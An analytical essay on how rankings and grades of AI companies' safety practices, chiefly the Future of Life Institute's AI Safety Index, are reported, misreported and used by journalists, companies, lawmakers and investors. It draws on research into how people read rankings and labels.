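The Future of Life Institute itself often puts rank first. The headline of its July 2025 press release, Hardin's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (2025), began with the ranking and left the failings of the whole industry to the second half. In July 2026 the institute's list of key findings began with the three companies that "stay on top", followed by Meta's rise, xAI's fall and Mistral scoring "dead last". The Future of Life Institute (2026) introduced the same edition in its newsletter with the question "who's doing better, and who's doing worse?"

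Its December 2025 release, by contrast, began with practices falling short of public commitments.

A headline about rank can also leave it unclear whether one company got worse or another improved. "Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI" sounds like a decline at Google DeepMind, but Hardin attributed the change partly to OpenAI, which had published its whistleblowing policy and given the institute information for the index.

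The institute has two aims, and different headlines serve each. According to its two-page summary, it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies and to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty promises. Headlines that name winners and losers serve the first aim, because a company has less reason to worry about a story in which nobody stands out. The finding that no company is good enough is more useful to a policymaker deciding whether an industry needs regulation.

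### What a mistake in the ranking costs

The AFP story on NDTV listed three Chinese companies in the lower half of the ranking, with DeepSeek fifth, Alibaba Cloud sixth and Z.ai eighth. In the Future of Life Institute's table, DeepSeek and Z.ai are the other way round, with Z.ai fifth (0.88, a D-) and DeepSeek eighth (0.47, an F). NDTV said it had changed only the headline, so the mistake was probably AFP's, and other outlets that subscribe to AFP may have printed it too.

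An attentive reader could have caught the mistake, because AFP wrote earlier in the same story that xAI had dropped to seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral, which fits only if DeepSeek was eighth. But a list with two names swapped looks as plausible as the correct one. If AFP had printed the grades next to the places, a company with an F would have appeared above two with a D-, and an editor would have been more likely to notice.

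The story gave readers almost nothing about DeepSeek and Z.ai except their rank. Someone choosing between the two companies' models would have picked the wrong one as the higher scorer. AFP correctly reported that DeepSeek had ignored the institute's survey, but Z.ai had answered it, so the mistake made it look as though the less cooperative company had done better.

A reader who wanted to know whether either company was adequate would have missed nothing, because the institute considered both inadequate. But AFP also got the absolute grades wrong when it wrote that all nine companies were "failing" on existential threats, although three had received a D+ or a D. That exaggerates how badly the leaders did, but it doesn't reverse the order of any two companies or make an inadequate company look adequate.

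### How companies answer

Companies that have responded to the grades have mostly described their safety work in general terms. After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Reuters that the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". OpenAI said that it shared its frameworks and research, invested heavily in safety and tested its models "rigorously". xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond.

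Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not dispute their rankings, their grades or any of the evidence. They described what they do without saying whether it was enough. Google DeepMind came closest to saying so with the phrase "at pace with capabilities". To support that claim, the company would have to show how dangerous its models have become and that its safeguards have improved by as much.

Readers can learn more from objections to the method. In July 2025, Google DeepMind complained that SaferAI had not counted all of the company's safety work. This is a real limit of SaferAI's rating, which covers only published frameworks. Mistral argued that the index suits closed models better than open ones, and told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk. Mistral was proposing a different standard, under which a company earns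 credit for letting outsiders examine its models. A rater could accept that as one criterion among several without excusing Mistral from testing for dangerous capabilities.

Companies can also respond by answering the survey or refusing to. In December 2025, Tegmark told Kulp that Meta was now the only one of the five American companies that didn't answer it. By July 2026, Meta was answering and xAI had stopped.

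#### Advertising a first place

A company has reason to quote whichever part of a rating flatters it. Anthropic could truthfully say that it has come first in every edition of the AI Safety Index. It would have less reason to add that its latest grade was a C+ and that the institute considers even the best companies inadequate.

IBM publicised its result in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures disclosure rather than safety. The company scored 95 out of 100 and came first. The score and the rank gave the same impression, so IBM could fairly have quoted either one alone.

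EU law requires a visual advertisement for a fridge to show its energy class along with the full range of classes on the label, so that shoppers can see how far it is from the top. A rater of AI companies could set a similar rule for anyone who quotes its results. A company that mentions its rank would also have to give its grade, the top of the scale and the number of companies rated. The rater could not force a company to comply, but it could publicly correct one that didn't.

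### Lawmakers and officials

Legislators can use a rating to argue that a whole industry needs rules or to put pressure on particular companies. The argument for industry-wide rules needs an absolute result, because a bill that covers every frontier developer is easier to justify if even the highest-rated one falls short. Tegmark uses the index this way when he calls for binding standards like those for medicine, food and aircraft.

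The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence of secrecy across the industry. The index suited that argument because it scores companies against a fixed list of disclosures. Rishi Bommasani led work on the index and was also a lead writer of the report, so the source was not wholly independent.

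Officials may also trust a rater without using its grades. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. Neither project requires knowing how the companies ranked, so a politician's link with the institute is weak evidence that the index has influenced policy.

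An investigator can use a low grade to decide where to look, but the grade is an average of expert opinions, so an F doesn't establish that a company broke a law. The evidence sheets behind the grade are more useful because they record facts the investigator can check, such as a missing safety framework or an undisclosed incident.

#### A case in which rank made no difference

In June 2026 the US government restricted a model from Anthropic, the company at the top of the index. The Future of Life Institute reported that the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. AFP's report on NDTV called the model Mythos and said the government lifted its ban on 30 June. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

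Anthropic and OpenAI ranked first and second in the index at the time. The government was deciding whether it could accept the release of particular models with dangerous abilities, and it couldn't judge that from a company's rank. A company can have the best safety practices of the nine companies and also build the most dangerous model. This may often happen, because the companies with the most capable models also tend to have the most money and staff for safety work.

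Anthropic's high rank didn't help it keep a Pentagon contract. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company forfeited the contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had its own minimum requirement, and Anthropic's safety limits kept the company from meeting it.

### When a decision needs a threshold

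A licensing authority must be able to refuse every applicant. Tegmark's favourite comparison, which he gave to Kulp, is a sandwich shop that can't open near Times Square until a health inspector has checked the kitchen. If the inspector only ranked kitchens and licensed the best three, three shops would open even if every kitchen had rats, and the fourth-best shop would stay closed even if every kitchen were spotless.

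A threshold is also fairer to an applicant who fails. A health inspector can tell a restaurant owner to get rid of the rats and reapply. An owner who hears only that three other kitchens were cleaner doesn't know how much improvement would be enough, and could make every repair and still rank below them if they improved too.

Ranking makes sense in licensing when something other than safety limits the number of licences. If a city has room for only three market stalls, it can reject the unsafe applicants and then choose the best three of the rest. Frontier AI has no such natural limit on the number of safe companies.

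Government purchasing often works in two steps as well. Under long-standing US federal rules, an agency can check each proposal against its requirements and buy from the cheapest bidder that meets them, without ranking the acceptable proposals by quality. For other purchases, it compares quality and price and may pay more for a better product. An agency buying an AI service could combine the two methods by setting minimum safety requirements and then comparing the suppliers that meet them.

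eWeek listed what a buyer should ask AI suppliers for, including current test results, independent testing where available, procedures for handling incidents, monitoring after release and an explanation of any major change to safety commitments. A buyer could turn several of these into conditions, for example by refusing any supplier that has no incident procedure. The index can't replace such checks, because it doesn't grade the particular service a buyer would install.

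Investors already use both relative rankings and absolute standards in other fields. The index long known as the Dow Jones Sustainability World Index selects roughly the highest-scoring 10% of large companies in each industry, so no industry can fail as a whole. Norway's sovereign wealth fund can exclude a company that earns 30% or more of its income from coal for power generation, even if its competitors earn more. An investor who chose AI companies by rank would always find one to buy, but an investor who required at least a B from the Future of Life Institute would not have found any so far.

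### Experiments on how people read ratings

Research on other ratings suggests that people pay more attention to a rank than to the information behind it. In *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (2013), Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith studied the *U.S. News* college rankings, which had listed some colleges in order of rank and others alphabetically, with data on their quality. Moving up one place brought a college about 1% more applications when the magazine showed the rank. The same underlying differences had no measurable effect when it listed colleges alphabetically, even though readers had the data and an explanation of the method.

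Devin Pope found something similar for hospitals in *Reacting to Rankings* (2009). *U.S. News* printed a numerical quality score beside each hospital's rank, so patients and their doctors could have used the score and ignored the rank. Pope compared changes in rank with changes in the number of non-emergency patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Hospitals that rose in rank attracted more of these patients, even after he took the score into account. Changes in rank shifted the average hospital's number of these patients by about 5% from one year to the next.

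Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both examined real, high-stakes decisions. If readers of AI grades behave the same way, they may not consider how low Anthropic's 2.66 is, even if the score is printed next to "1st".

Christopher Hsee tested one reason for this in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). He asked students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger one. Students who saw only one offered $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger. Without a comparison, they couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot, so they relied on the cover, which anyone can judge.

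A reader who sees only that SaferAI gave Anthropic 34% can't tell how good that score is. Adding the other companies' scores helps the reader compare them, but it makes 34% look good because nobody scored higher. To judge whether 34% is enough, the reader needs a reference point such as the score a barely adequate company would get.

#### Hospital reports and food labels

In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), Ellen Peters and colleagues gave 303 adults reports on invented hospitals, then asked them to answer questions about the reports and choose a hospital. People understood more, and more often chose a better hospital, when the researchers left out the less relevant details. They also did better when higher numbers meant better care (nurses per patient) than when lower numbers did (patients per nurse). The simpler formats helped people with weak number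 skills most.

Food labels offer a more direct test of letters. Manon Egnell and colleagues (2018) showed about 12,000 people in 12 countries sets of three pizzas, cakes or breakfast cereals and asked them to rank each set by nutritional quality. They ranked the foods first without a front-of-pack label and then with one of five kinds. Nutri-Score, which gives each food a coloured letter from A to E, improved their answers most. Some of the researchers were on the team that developed Nutri-Score, so independent replications deserve extra weight.

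Better understanding may change behaviour only a little. Pauline Ducrot and colleagues (2016) had 11,981 French adults fill a basket in a simulated online supermarket, with one of four labels or none. Baskets averaged 8.7 with the coloured letters and 9.3 without a label, on a nutritional scale from −15 to 40 where lower is healthier. The letters did better than the other labels, but their improvement over no label was about 1% of the length of the scale, and participants did not have to pay for the food or eat it.

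These results partly apply to AI grades. They support short tables, clear letters and a consistent direction of scoring, which people reading about an unfamiliar industry probably need at least as much as food shoppers do. But Egnell's participants ranked foods, and participants in the other studies chose between options or put a price on them. A format can be excellent for those tasks and still leave people believing that the best option is good enough. Shoppers also learn what a C means by seeing many labelled foods every week, whereas the AI Safety Index appears twice a year.

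A rater could test whether marking an "adequate" level helps readers understand its grades. It could show the July 2026 results to two groups of 400 people, giving one group the ranks and letters and the other the same table with a line marked "adequate" above every company. It would ask both groups whether the rater considers Anthropic's safety practices sufficient. If 50% of the first group and 60% of the second answered correctly, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.
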